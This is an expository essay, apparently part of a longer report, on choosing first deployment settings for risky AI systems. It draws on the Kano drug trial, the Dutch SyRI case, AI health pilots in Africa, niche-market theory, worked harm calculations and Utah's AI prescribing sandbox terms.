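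The government's help did not solve the problem. According to Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), which asked the US Supreme Court to stop the families' lawsuits, the families alleged that Nigeria's military government had supplied a letter requesting the trial and assigned doctors to it. Pfizer argued that the families had not alleged that officials knew of any failure to get consent. That argument concerned whether American courts could hear the case, but it also shows that official support may be poor evidence that the patients agreed. The lawsuits also described critics who kept quiet because they thought the government would not tolerate them, and a lack of objections is weak evidence of consent when people are afraid to object.

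Compensation took 15 years. Thirty families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001, a judge ruled in 2005 that the case belonged in Nigeria, and an appeals court revived it in 2009. The law firm McGuireWoods cites press reports of a separate settlement of about $75 million with the Nigerian authorities. In 2010 Pfizer was using DNA tests to identify genuine claimants, according to a news report listed in a U.S. Department of Justice brief. Families received $175,000 in compensation in 2011.

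The trial may also have harmed children who had nothing to do with it. In 2003 leaders in Kano and two other northern states told parents to refuse the polio vaccine, which they suspected of containing HIV or drugs that cause infertility. One of the boycott's leaders said his people had been "used as guinea pigs" in the Pfizer trial. The boycott in Kano lasted 11 months. Polio spread from Nigeria to several countries that had been free of it, and Jegede cites a report that the wider outbreak paralyzed more than 1,500 children. Jegede also blames party politics, the Iraq war and an unpopular population policy for the boycott, so nobody can say how many of those cases resulted from the trial. But a developer estimating exposure for a first site should include the chance that a scandal there will turn people against other, better treatments.

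### SyRI: poor districts and a secret model

The Dutch government used a welfare-fraud system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poor neighborhoods whose residents had little to gain from it. A 2014 law let agencies link official records in 17 categories, including debts, housing and education, to find households that might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The software compared each household with the government's secret risk model and flagged addresses for investigation. Projects covered districts of Capelle aan den IJssel, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Rotterdam. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud.

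Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it found the system too opaque for anyone to check, and the people it flagged were not automatically told. It also saw a risk that the model would reflect prejudices about poor people and immigrants. The government did not appeal.

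Choosing poor districts was not absurd, since more people there receive benefits, and the court did not say that such a choice is always unlawful. But it can produce misleading evidence. Suppose a poor district and a rich one have 5,000 households each, and in each district 100 households are committing some kind of fraud. If officials search only the poor district and find half of those households, the records will show 50 cases there and none in the rich district, which looks like a good reason to search the poor one again.

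The burden on honest people would be just as uneven. If the software also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 4,900 honest households, investigators would have 245 innocent households on their list and 50 guilty ones. All 245 would be in the poor district, although any money recovered would help taxpayers everywhere. Running the system in both districts would have been fairer and shown whether its assumptions were right.

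In Kano, Pfizer could at least argue that the sick children might benefit from the drug. SyRI's first subjects had no comparable need for the system, so starting with them had to be justified by its usefulness to everyone else. That justification requires stronger evidence that the system works and a better way to challenge its mistakes, and SyRI had neither.

### Protection by exclusion

One response to cases like Kano is to exclude vulnerable people from early trials. The rule is easy to enforce and removes the temptation to pick people who can't object. Under it, a developer would test the scan-reading program on adults in a well-staffed hospital and offer it to poor clinics once it had a long track record.

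Protecting a group by excluding it has had a serious drawback in medicine. The Publication Plan notes that earlier guidance meant to protect pregnant people led to their exclusion from clinical trials. An excluded group still needs treatment, so doctors have to choose between withholding a drug and guessing at the dose. The group still bears the risk of an experiment, but nobody records the results. For this reason, under the current Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion.

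AI systems have the same problem to a greater degree, because they may work differently in places where nobody has tested them. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most of the training data for large language models comes from rich countries' health systems, so the models may not suit the diseases, record-keeping and resources of poorer countries. For example, a model might recommend a brain scan in a town that has no scanner. *Beyond the Growth* found 596 registered clinical trials of AI between 2011 and 2025, in only 62 countries. The trials were heavily concentrated geographically, and more than 100 countries had none.

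Excluding a group from early deployment makes the most sense when testing with another group would teach the same things and the delay is short. If the program's file-format bugs will show up in any hospital, there is no reason to look for them at the remote clinic. Once those bugs are fixed, only testing at the clinic can show how well the software works with the old scanner and untrained staff there, and the software can run silently first.

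### Poor countries as test sites

The opposite worry is that companies test in poor countries because it is easy. *Clinical Trial Ethical Challenges in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* says that trials there can be easier and less expensive to run, though they can also improve research facilities and access to care. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* uses the term "ethics dumping" for exporting unethical research practices to other countries. It also describes fears of "digital colonialism," in which richer countries use poorer countries' health data and keep the benefits.

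A similar argument arose over medical trials in 1997, when Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attacked studies in Africa that gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo, although researchers knew that the drug zidovudine reduced transmission to their babies. Defenders replied that several American review boards had approved the study and that there was no point in testing treatments Africans could not afford. Both sides were arguing about what the treatment being tested should be compared with. The defenders had a good case for testing something cheaper than the best American care, but a cheaper treatment would help Africans only if someone then supplied it.

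The dispute is now about Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a $50 million pilot to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028. That is $50,000 per clinic, including technology and technical support. Rwanda is first, with tests in more than 50 clinics (Africanews, *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics*, 2026). Semafor's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* calls Rwanda the "initial testing ground" and says it was chosen because it has a severe shortage of health workers and a government enthusiastic about technology.

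Critics are concerned about the program's timing and terms. TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems* notes that the program follows the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and cuts by other Western governments. Aid cuts worsen the care that the AI is compared with, so they make the AI look more valuable even if patients end up worse off than before the cuts.

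*Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) compares such programs to the old practice of requiring countries to spend aid on the donor's goods. By one estimate, that practice raised project costs by 15 to 30 percent. Free credits that work with only one company's models could have a similar effect, because a ministry will build its records and train its staff around those models. George also looks at a three-year agreement that Anthropic, another AI company, signed with Rwanda in February 2026. The public announcement doesn't specify how the agreement handles data, what prices will apply when the credits run out, or how Rwanda could leave.

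Bill Gates, however, argues that it would be unfair to wait. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) quotes his prediction that, left to the market, AI will benefit "a very narrow part of the world," which he calls "a great injustice." Rwanda's government has its own reasons for taking part. The country has about one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number. Medical Device Network reports that Paula Ingabire, the technology minister, said at Davos that the government would build decision tools for its more than 60,000 community health workers. Malaria accounts for about 70 percent of the cases those workers handle, according to HIFA's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026), and the government wants help diagnosing it and predicting outbreaks.

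Rwanda had that record of need and had already hired drones to carry its blood supplies, so it is hardly a passive test site. Its officials have also been willing to go slowly. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a silent trial there, which a global health nonprofit and its partners ran before any live use, partly to show the government that the tool was worth having.

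George doesn't oppose the programs and says they could do real good, so the disagreement is mostly about terms. The critics have the better case on those. A government's choice is good evidence that the country needs help, but weaker evidence that the contract is fair, because today's ministers receive the free credits and their successors will pay the bills. The Gates Foundation seems to accept part of this criticism. One of its directors told Reuters that governments' fear of depending on one supplier had shaped a separate $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which will release African-language datasets openly.

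The evidence of benefit is also thin for a program of this size. Horizon1000 set its target of 1,000 clinics months before the Nairobi trial that found no significant improvement in patients' health was published. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warns against celebrating the earlier, more favorable Nairobi results too soon. This is a good reason to treat the first 50 clinics as a test and make expansion to the other 950 depend on the outcome, though it doesn't justify keeping AI out of Rwanda.

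### Checks before the first use

Local approval should come from a body that can say no and that answers to the people at risk. For the second Nairobi trial, Agweyu and colleagues had approval from a Kenyan ethics committee, two county authorities and the national science commission. But Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so no device regulator reviewed the tool itself. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), adds that approved AI can still do harm, "so oversight has to stay active." Some countries will need money and outside experts to provide this oversight. *Ethics, emergencies and Ebola clinical trials* warns that review committees in affected African countries could easily be overwhelmed in an epidemic, when developers are most likely to be in a hurry.

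People also need a real right to refuse, meaning that those who decline still get care at least as good as they had before. Of the 10,913 eligible patients in the Nairobi trial, 322 (about 3 percent) declined to take part. A refusal rate of zero would have been more worrying, since it might have meant that patients didn't know they could say no. However, the researchers switched the tool on for particular clinicians, so a patient who declined may still have seen someone who was using it. A clinic can fix this by letting staff turn the tool off for a single visit. Individual bystanders can't opt out of a drone route, but enough objections from residents could trigger a formal review.

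Compensation is hard to design. In the earlier example, the program misses 20 serious findings a year at the remote clinic. Most of those patients might have gone undiagnosed anyway, but one who canceled a trip to the city because the program found nothing is much worse off because of it. Few families could prove which group they belong to, so a flat payment for every confirmed miss would be simpler. At $2,000 each, the payments would total $40,000 a year, or $20 for each of the clinic's 2,000 scans, which may well be more than the software costs. They would also give the developer a reason not to look for misses, so someone else should do the checking. The clinic should keep a secure record of whose scans the program read, or families may one day have to prove, as in Kano, that they were involved at all.

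Whether a clinic can keep using the system after the free period depends on the price. At AI Consult's four cents per patient, a clinic with 20,000 visits a year would pay about $800 in model fees. Many clinics could afford that, but it doesn't cover computers, support or the records system. Agweyu and colleagues also say that commercial use of the full product would have to be negotiated separately. Before the first patient, a host should get the later price and the right to take its data to another supplier in writing. If the developer may withdraw the system, the contract should require enough notice for the clinic to return to its previous way of working.

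The developer should also commit in advance to publishing the results, even if they are bad. A Nigerian government panel called the Kano trial illegal, but its report stayed secret until *The Washington Post* saw a copy in 2006, ten years after the children were treated. The Nairobi researchers published their disappointing main result about a year after enrolling the last patient and presented the findings to Kenya's health ministry and Penda's managers. Patients also deserve an account in a language they speak, posted at the clinic where they agreed to take part.

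## Choosing between a high-need niche and an easy commercial market

A developer with several acceptable sites may still have to choose between people who badly need its system and people who will pay for it. Remote clinics whose patients often go untreated are a high-need niche, while a chain of city clinics, where nearly everyone can already see a clinician, is an easy commercial market.

### The case for the market

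Revenue from a commercial market can fund the safety work. At $5 a case, a city chain with 200,000 cases a year brings the developer $1 million, enough for a small team to investigate failures full-time. Remote clinics with 2,000 cases a year bring in $10,000, which might pay one engineer for a month.

The city also reveals rare faults sooner, because it has 100 times as many cases.

City patients are also better protected. Someone who distrusts the AI can see a clinician instead, so agreeing to use it is a real choice, and the developer can treat a sudden fall in use as a sign that something is wrong. If the AI prescribes the wrong drug, the patient may be ten minutes from a hospital.

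The weakness of an easy market is that the system may do its users little good. For experimental technologies, Van de Poel rejects the view that a company should be free to sell anything that doesn't hurt others. Such technologies may always cause harm that nobody has foreseen, and he thinks it permissible to expose people to that possibility only if there is some benefit to expect. An easy market can meet this condition, since getting an acne prescription without losing an afternoon at a clinic is a benefit, but that benefit wouldn't justify much risk.

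### The case for the niche

In a high-need niche, the system does more good per case, and a fault reaches fewer people before somebody stops the system. The choice is also easier to defend in public. If a patient dies, a developer whose patients had no other treatment is in a much stronger position than one whose system only saved patients a trip. The drawbacks are that a niche brings in little money and the developer learns slowly from it.

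Some researchers think society should create niches on purpose. *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation*, by Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, proposed "strategic niche management" for cleaner technologies, which usually could not match established ones on price and performance. Under this approach, governments or firms temporarily shelter a promising technology while people learn to use it, perhaps through a subsidy or an exemption from the usual tests that managers, customers and regulators apply. One aim is to find out whether the technology is desirable at all.

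Schot, Kemp and colleagues (1999), in *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition*, studied 12 European experiments with electric vehicles and other alternatives to the private gasoline car. The most useful experiments tested whether a design worked and whether people accepted it, and also let users develop new habits, which could show that the designers had misunderstood what people needed. The environmental benefits were generally negligible because the experiments were small, and none had a substantial effect on employment. The report also says that many demonstration projects in transport end when their funding does. It advises planners to think about the next stage from the start, either by enlarging an experiment or by linking it with similar ones elsewhere.

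Starting small is less of a drawback in medicine. A few dozen electric cars do almost nothing for a city's air, but a patient who is treated successfully gets the full benefit even if the program never grows. The funding problem is just as serious, though, because patients may depend on the system by the time a grant runs out.

Protection can also go too far. *Learning to shield* compares rules that protected electric vehicles with rules that protected drugs for patients in high need. Regulators and companies had to learn how broad, strong and long-lasting the protection should be, often only after the policy was in force. It makes sense to shelter the developer of a risky AI system from the need to earn money at once, but not from safety checks, which are the protection that patients with no alternative need most.

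### Customers with no alternative

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, made a commercial argument for starting with people whom existing products don't reach. *Foundations for Growth*, which he co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review, advises companies to "compete against nonconsumption," meaning to sell to people who can't use existing products because they cost too much or are too complicated. These people are easier to win than a rival's customers. A new market should pass three tests: the customers previously lacked the money or skill to do the job themselves, they will welcome a simple product, and the product helps them do something they were already trying to do.

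An AI that treats patients at a remote clinic passes all three. The same AI sold to a city hospital has to outperform experienced clinicians from the first day. Christensen and his co-authors think that forcing a new technology into an established market is very expensive and always fails. Companies keep trying, they argue, because middle managers decide which ideas to put forward for funding. These managers fear for their reputations if they back a product with no assured market, so they favor projects aimed at large, obvious markets. A developer that chooses the city may therefore have followed its ordinary budget process without seriously comparing the two markets.

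The transistor began in a niche. It was at first more expensive than the vacuum tube, but it was smaller and used less power. According to the Computer History Museum's *Transistorized Consumer Products Appear*, the first American consumer product to use one was a $229.50 hearing aid in 1952. People who needed hearing aids would pay extra for something small. Remote clinics also have a need, but they don't have the money to finance a technology's early years as those customers did.

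Christensen's wider theory holds that simple products which start at the edge of a market improve until they overwhelm the established firms. It has not held up well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports a survey of experts on 77 of the cases Christensen and a co-author had used to illustrate it. Only seven cases (9 percent) had all four of the theory's main elements. In 78 percent of the cases, the experts did not think established firms were giving customers more than they needed. One doctor questioned whether surgery could ever do so, since that would mean offering patients too little risk of death.

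The record in health care is mixed as well. *Will Disruptive Innovations Cure Health Care?* (Christensen, Bohmer and Kenagy, 2000) argued that some of the innovations that would greatly improve American health care were ready but could not find backers. Walk-in clinics in shops were supposed to be one such innovation, but the Christensen Institute, which promotes Christensen's ideas, concedes that they have not transformed care as people once expected.

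The survey tested what happens to established firms, so it doesn't refute the advice to begin with people who have nothing. But that advice is about growth, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a guide to need or safety. *Foundations for Growth* counts among its success stories a Japanese phone company whose nonconsumers were teenagers who wanted an easy way to download ring tones. Customer satisfaction is also weak evidence of safety in the places where this strategy works best. While the buyer of a cheap radio can hear that it sounds tinny, a patient who has never seen a doctor can't tell that a treatment is worse than what a doctor would have given.

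### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI system treats one condition without a clinician. Its developer thinks that in a well-equipped city it causes serious harm in 1 to 10 cases per 10,000. Clinicians cause serious harm in 3 cases per 10,000. For people who would otherwise go untreated, the AI prevents half of the serious harm the condition would cause.

The remote clinics have 2,000 cases a year. Without the AI, 30 percent of patients would get no treatment, and 2 percent of the untreated would come to serious harm. The AI causes twice as much harm per case there as in the city because nobody is nearby to correct its mistakes. The city market has 200,000 cases. Only 1 percent would otherwise go untreated, and 0.5 percent of those would come to serious harm, since untreated patients can still reach an emergency room.

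In each setting,

net harms averted = harm from going untreated that the AI prevents + harm clinicians would have caused − harm the AI causes

| Per year | Remote clinics | City market |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would otherwise go untreated | 600 | 2,000 |
| Serious harms among them without the AI | 12 | 10 |
| Harms the AI prevents by treating them | 6 | 5 |
| Harms clinicians would have caused in the other cases | 0.4 | 59 |
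| Harms the AI causes, at the low and high rates | 0.4 to 4 | 20 to 200 |
| Net harms averted at the low rate | +6.0 | +44 |
| Net harms averted at the high rate | +2.4 | −136 |

The clinics benefit on balance across the whole range. In the city, the AI could do seven times as much good as it could at the clinics, or it could seriously harm 136 more people a year than the present system does. The outcome there depends almost entirely on whether the AI is safer than the clinicians it replaces. The city breaks even when the AI's rate of serious harm is about 3.2 in 10,000 cases. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is lower would take about 9,300 cases without a serious harm. The city handles that many cases in 17 days, while the clinics would need more than four and a half years.

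The result for the clinics depends on two assumptions that need checking. If the AI prevented only a quarter of the harm from going untreated, instead of half, the clinics would be slightly worse off with it at the high rate. They would also be worse off at that rate if fewer than about 18 percent of their patients would otherwise go untreated. Both numbers describe the comparator, so the developer can learn a lot about them from the clinics' records and a household survey before treating anyone.

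The city also has a high-need niche, the 2,000 patients who would otherwise go untreated. If the developer could offer the AI only to them, perhaps through a free clinic, it would avert 3.0 to 4.8 serious harms a year, and a hospital would be close by. Even if 2,000 ordinary patients also came, it would still avert a net 1.6 to 5.2 serious harms a year. This option is easy to overlook, perhaps because the developer would earn very little from it.

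### A bigger niche or a smaller market

A developer can enlarge the niche by signing up more clinics. A network with 15,000 cases a year and the same level of need would avert between 18 and 45 serious harms. At best, it would do as much good as the entire city market, and it would carry no risk of a net loss within the assumed range. It would also reach 9,300 cases in seven or eight months. Schot and colleagues recommend linking experiments in this way.

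Finding enough clinics with the same need is difficult. The developer will probably start with the neediest, and later ones may need the system less because they have a visiting nurse or a better road to town. In a group of clinics where only 10 percent of patients would otherwise go untreated, the result per 2,000 cases ranges from −1.5 to +2.1. A network can expand beyond its high-need niche without anyone noticing, unless somebody measures the need again at each new clinic.

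The alternative is to limit the city market to a capped trial. A trial of 9,300 cases with no serious harm allowed would be too strict, because even an AI at the low rate would fail it 61 percent of the time by chance. Passing a trial of 20,000 cases with up to two serious harms allowed would give the same 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the break-even point. An AI at the low rate would pass this trial about 68 percent of the time, and one at the high rate would almost never pass.

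If the AI is bad, running all 20,000 cases would seriously harm about 14 more people than usual care. Stopping the trial at the third serious harm would usually reduce this excess to about two, because at the high rate the third harm would come after roughly 3,000 cases. That works only if somebody discovers each harm quickly, so the trial needs a clinician to check on every patient.

The clinics can make such a trial safer by going first. At the high rate, the AI would cause about four serious harms in their first year, and the chance of a clean year, with no serious harms, would be only 2 percent. At the low rate, that chance would be 67 percent. A clean year would be good evidence against the high rate, but much weaker evidence against a middle rate of 5 in 10,000. At that rate, the AI would have a clean year at the clinics 14 percent of the time and then cause a net 36 serious harms a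 year in the city.

### Three decision rules

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The developer multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. The table shows this calculation for an AI with either the low rate or the high rate.

| | Remote clinics | Whole city market | City trial of 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
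| Expected net harms averted if each rate is equally likely | +4.2 | −46 | −4.6 |
| Expected net harms averted if the low rate is 90 percent likely | +5.7 | +26 | +2.6 |
| Serious harms the AI causes at the high rate | 4 | 200 | 20 |

A developer would choose the clinics unless it was at least about 78 percent confident in the low rate, in which case it would choose the whole city. This rule is easy to abuse, because a company that wants the city's revenue only has to become slightly more confident in its product. Someone without a stake in the decision should supply the probabilities.

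A regulator can avoid the argument about probabilities by setting a ceiling on worst-case harm. Suppose it refuses any first deployment that could cause more than 20 serious harms in a year at the worst plausible rate. The clinics pass easily and the trial just passes, but the citywide deployment fails, however confident the developer is.

Someone still has to set the ceiling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The leading AI companies set their own limits, based mostly on what a model can do. They apply these limits in different ways and often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin is there in case the assessment missed something or a safeguard fails. In the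 example, a regulator who suspected that the true worst rate was twice the developer's figure would cut the trial to 10,000 cases.

A ceiling on risk takes no account of benefit. A regulator who considered only the ceiling would keep the AI out of the clinics too, and 12 untreated patients there would come to serious harm each year without anyone breaking a rule. Safety engineers partly address this with the principle that people should reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the ceiling. But that principle doesn't establish when a larger benefit justifies accepting a risk. Another established principle, "globally at least equivalent," allows one risk to increase if another falls by at least as much. A developer who applied it carelessly could offset deaths in one town against lives saved in another.

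The third rule considers the value of information, meaning how much the lessons from a setting improve later decisions. When the two rates are equally likely, the city trial is expected to add 4.6 serious harms, so counting only the first year's expected value would rule it out. But there is about a one in three chance that the AI is good and passes, in which case full use in the city would avert 44 serious harms in the following year. That averages to about 15 harms averted, so a year of full use is expected to more than offset the harms from the trial.

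Under this reasoning, the trial's patients take a risk mainly for the benefit of later patients. City patients are in a better position to accept that risk than remote ones because they can choose a clinician instead, but they have to know that the trial is mainly for other people's benefit. The argument also fails if nobody will act on the result. For example, a company that has already signed contracts with every clinic in the city will expand whatever the trial shows.

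In this example, the best plan is probably to start in the remote clinics and follow with a capped city trial if the first year goes well. This plan stays within the ceiling, helps the people with the greatest need first and still leads to a test in the city. But it takes a year longer than going straight to the trial, and if the AI is good, it could have averted 44 serious harms in the city during that year. A developer with strong evidence from silent running might therefore reasonably start in the clinics and the city at the same time, keeping the city trial capped.

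### The objection from ignorance

These calculations depend on numbers that the developer may have no basis for estimating. In a drug trial, researchers generally know what kinds of harm to look for, even if they can't say how likely each one is. With a new technology, even the kinds of harm may be unknown. Van de Poel therefore doesn't require a favorable ratio of benefit to risk, only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits.

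Ziosi and colleagues also worry that, where there is little past data, a single risk score can hide the uncertainty and make a guess look like a measurement. An estimate of "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" looks scientific even if it came from an informal guess by two engineers.

The objection is right about ratios. Nobody could responsibly say that the AI's benefits in the city are 1.3 times its risks. But it can still be possible to compare settings when much is unknown. In the clinics, the AI does more good than harm at every rate up to 16 in 10,000, which is well above the developer's pessimistic estimate, so nobody needs to know the true rate to make that choice. In the city, whether the AI does more good than harm depends on where the true rate falls within the developer's range, so somebody has to measure that rate before deciding whether to deploy there.

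Van de Poel's test of whether it is reasonable to expect some social benefit would be too weak to decide between the two places. The AI would pass in either one, just as drones would pass whether they delivered blood or lunch. His conditions about containing risks and scaling up deliberately are more useful here, because both count against beginning with 200,000 cases.

Starting in a smaller setting also limits the damage from harms that nobody has thought of, provided the harm stays there and somebody eventually notices it. Suppose patients who get treatment from a machine stop visiting the clinic, and 1 percent of them miss a diagnosis that a nurse would have made in passing. The formula doesn't cover this harm, which would affect 20 people a year at the remote clinics and 2,000 in the city. However, each of the 20 people at the remote clinics would have fewer ways to recover. The possibility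 of unknown harms is a good reason to start with a small group, but it doesn't show that the group should be poor.

### Making niches pay

If niches are often the better place to start but developers keep choosing commercial markets, governments can change what developers earn. The simplest way is to buy the service, as Rwanda did when it hired drones to carry blood. In the example, a health ministry that paid $100,000 a year for the AI at the remote clinics would spend $17,000 to $41,000 for each serious harm averted. If the same sum covered the 15,000-case network, the cost would fall to $2,200 to $5,500. An extra copy of software costs little, so a ministry gets much better value by buying for many clinics together, although each clinic still needs equipment and support.

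Direct purchase works when the product exists. When the product has yet to be developed, a company may fear that once it has paid for development, a government will push for a lower price. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made beforehand, to add a subsidy to the price of a product that meets a set standard, as long as the maker keeps its own price low. Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the first one, which they helped to design, in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

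Companies competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. A promise of 30 million doses a year was therefore worth $225 million in subsidies. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified, more than 150 million children had been immunized, and an estimated 700,000 lives had been saved.

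The vaccines were clearly worth buying, but it is harder to tell how much the commitment added, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Kremer and colleagues compare the program with purchases of rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, which had no such commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines. The pneumococcal vaccines were also already in late trials, so the program provides little evidence about whether a commitment can get a product developed when it is still far from ready.

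A similar fund for AI might pay $20 for each of the first 100,000 patients treated at remote clinics ($2 million in total) if the system passed an independent test and its later price stayed under a fixed limit. One lesson from the vaccine program is that if a fund only adds a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier can build a small factory and collect all the money slowly. An AI developer could do the same by serving the ten easiest clinics for years. The fund should therefore reserve money for each developer based on how many clinics, and which kinds, it commits to serve.

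It should pay for people as well as software. At the high rate, an on-call clinician who could correct the AI's mistakes as quickly as a city hospital does would prevent two additional serious harms a year at the remote clinics. Requiring the clinics' health service to pay a small part of the price would partly protect against a product that passes the test but nobody wants, though the charge has to be very low. Kremer and colleagues point out that losing a supplier or a country is far worse than overpaying slightly. They calculated that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would decline to take part.

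Governments can also make permission easier to get. In the United States, a medical device for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year can qualify for a humanitarian device exemption. According to the FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, the maker must show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk, given the alternatives, and that no comparable device is on the market, but it doesn't have to show that the device is effective. The review takes 75 days instead of 180, and there is no fee. In return, only institutions where an ethics board oversees the device's use may use it, and the label must say that its effectiveness has not been demonstrated.

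The exemption's limits on profit weaken it as an incentive. The FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* explains that makers may profit only from devices for children, or for adults with conditions that are absent or very rare in children. Even then, they may profit only up to the number of devices needed to treat 8,000 people a year, and any further sales must be without profit.

Most high-need niches for AI would not qualify for the exemption, because its limit is based on how many people in the whole country have the condition. The condition in the example affects only 2,000 people a year at the remote clinics, but another 200,000 have it in the city. Diabetic eye disease is also far too common to qualify, however few patients in a given county can get an exam. An exemption designed for AI would have to be based on the number of people who lack access to treatment, and it would have to end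 when they gained access. It would also have to require stronger evidence than the present exemption does. A rare disease may never have enough patients anywhere for a proper trial, but a common condition has plenty, so a developer that offers poor clinics an unproven treatment for one should have to explain why it has not tested the treatment somewhere else.

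## Setting caps, review stages and stopping rules

Once a developer has chosen a first setting, someone has to write a document that sets out what the system may do, who checks its work and when it must stop. Utah has published several of these for AI systems that prescribe drugs. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state used a regulatory sandbox, which lifts some rules for a limited trial under official supervision.

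Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the Office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions through a chatbot. This was a bigger step because the software was eventually meant to act without a doctor's approval.

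### The terms of a permission

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The table shows the main terms of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025.

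| Term | What the agreement says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | Renew existing prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs, with no new prescriptions, dose changes or controlled substances | Vitamins and blood thinners are on the same list |
| Cap on cases | None, though each patient gets a limited number of refills without seeing a clinician | How many people a fault could reach |
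| Human review | A physician approves renewals for the first 250 patients, reviews those for the next 1,000 afterward, then checks 5 to 10 percent a month | How soon the later reviews must happen |
| Stage gates | Measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI | What score is good enough |
| Reporting | Monthly figures, plus any complaint or harm the company becomes aware of | Who looks for harms that nobody reports |
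| Liability | Patients keep their legal remedies | Whether the company's own terms of service can limit them |
| Stopping rule | The Office or the company may end the agreement at any time for any reason | What would oblige the Office to end it |
| End date | 12 months after signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 months | How much of that time the system will be in use |

The lack of a cap matters most in the last stage. Suppose Doctronic renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, ten of which are dangerous. If physicians check 5 percent of the renewals, or 500, there is about a 60 percent chance that they see none of the dangerous ones. With a cap of 1,000 renewals a month, one would be dangerous, and physicians who still checked 500 would have an even chance of finding it. The cap would also limit the number of patients at risk while physicians looked.

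The end date had a simpler flaw. The 12 months began when the last party signed on October 24, 2025, but patients couldn't use the system until January, so the state lost more than two months of its trial. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots two weeks before the original term ran out on October 24, 2026. Utah has corrected the flaw in a newer agreement with another company, Nolla Health, by starting the 12 months on the day the company makes its system available to customers.

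### Three pilots compared

Legion Health, which Utah approved after Doctronic, renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's AI may not handle antipsychotics or benzodiazepines and must pass a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, but Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

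| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Mixed. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas | High. Up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care | Slight for most patients |
| What a bad mistake could do | Cause internal bleeding or leave a worsening illness untreated | Miss a patient who is suicidal or becoming manic | Irritate skin or delay the right diagnosis |
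| Physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5 to 10 percent a month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Legion has the strongest case on need, but a mistake with one of its patients could be fatal, so its narrow drug list and automatic handovers matter more than they would for acne. Nolla is in an easy commercial market, and its shorter review seems reasonable because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting damage. However, its AI has to make the diagnosis, whereas in the renewal pilots a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

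Doctronic's gate is weaker than it looks because the first stage spreads 250 patients across about 190 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug. If five of the 250 take a blood thinner and all five renewals are sound, the true failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45 percent. Medical Economics (2026) described the review as covering the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would have been a much better gate, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

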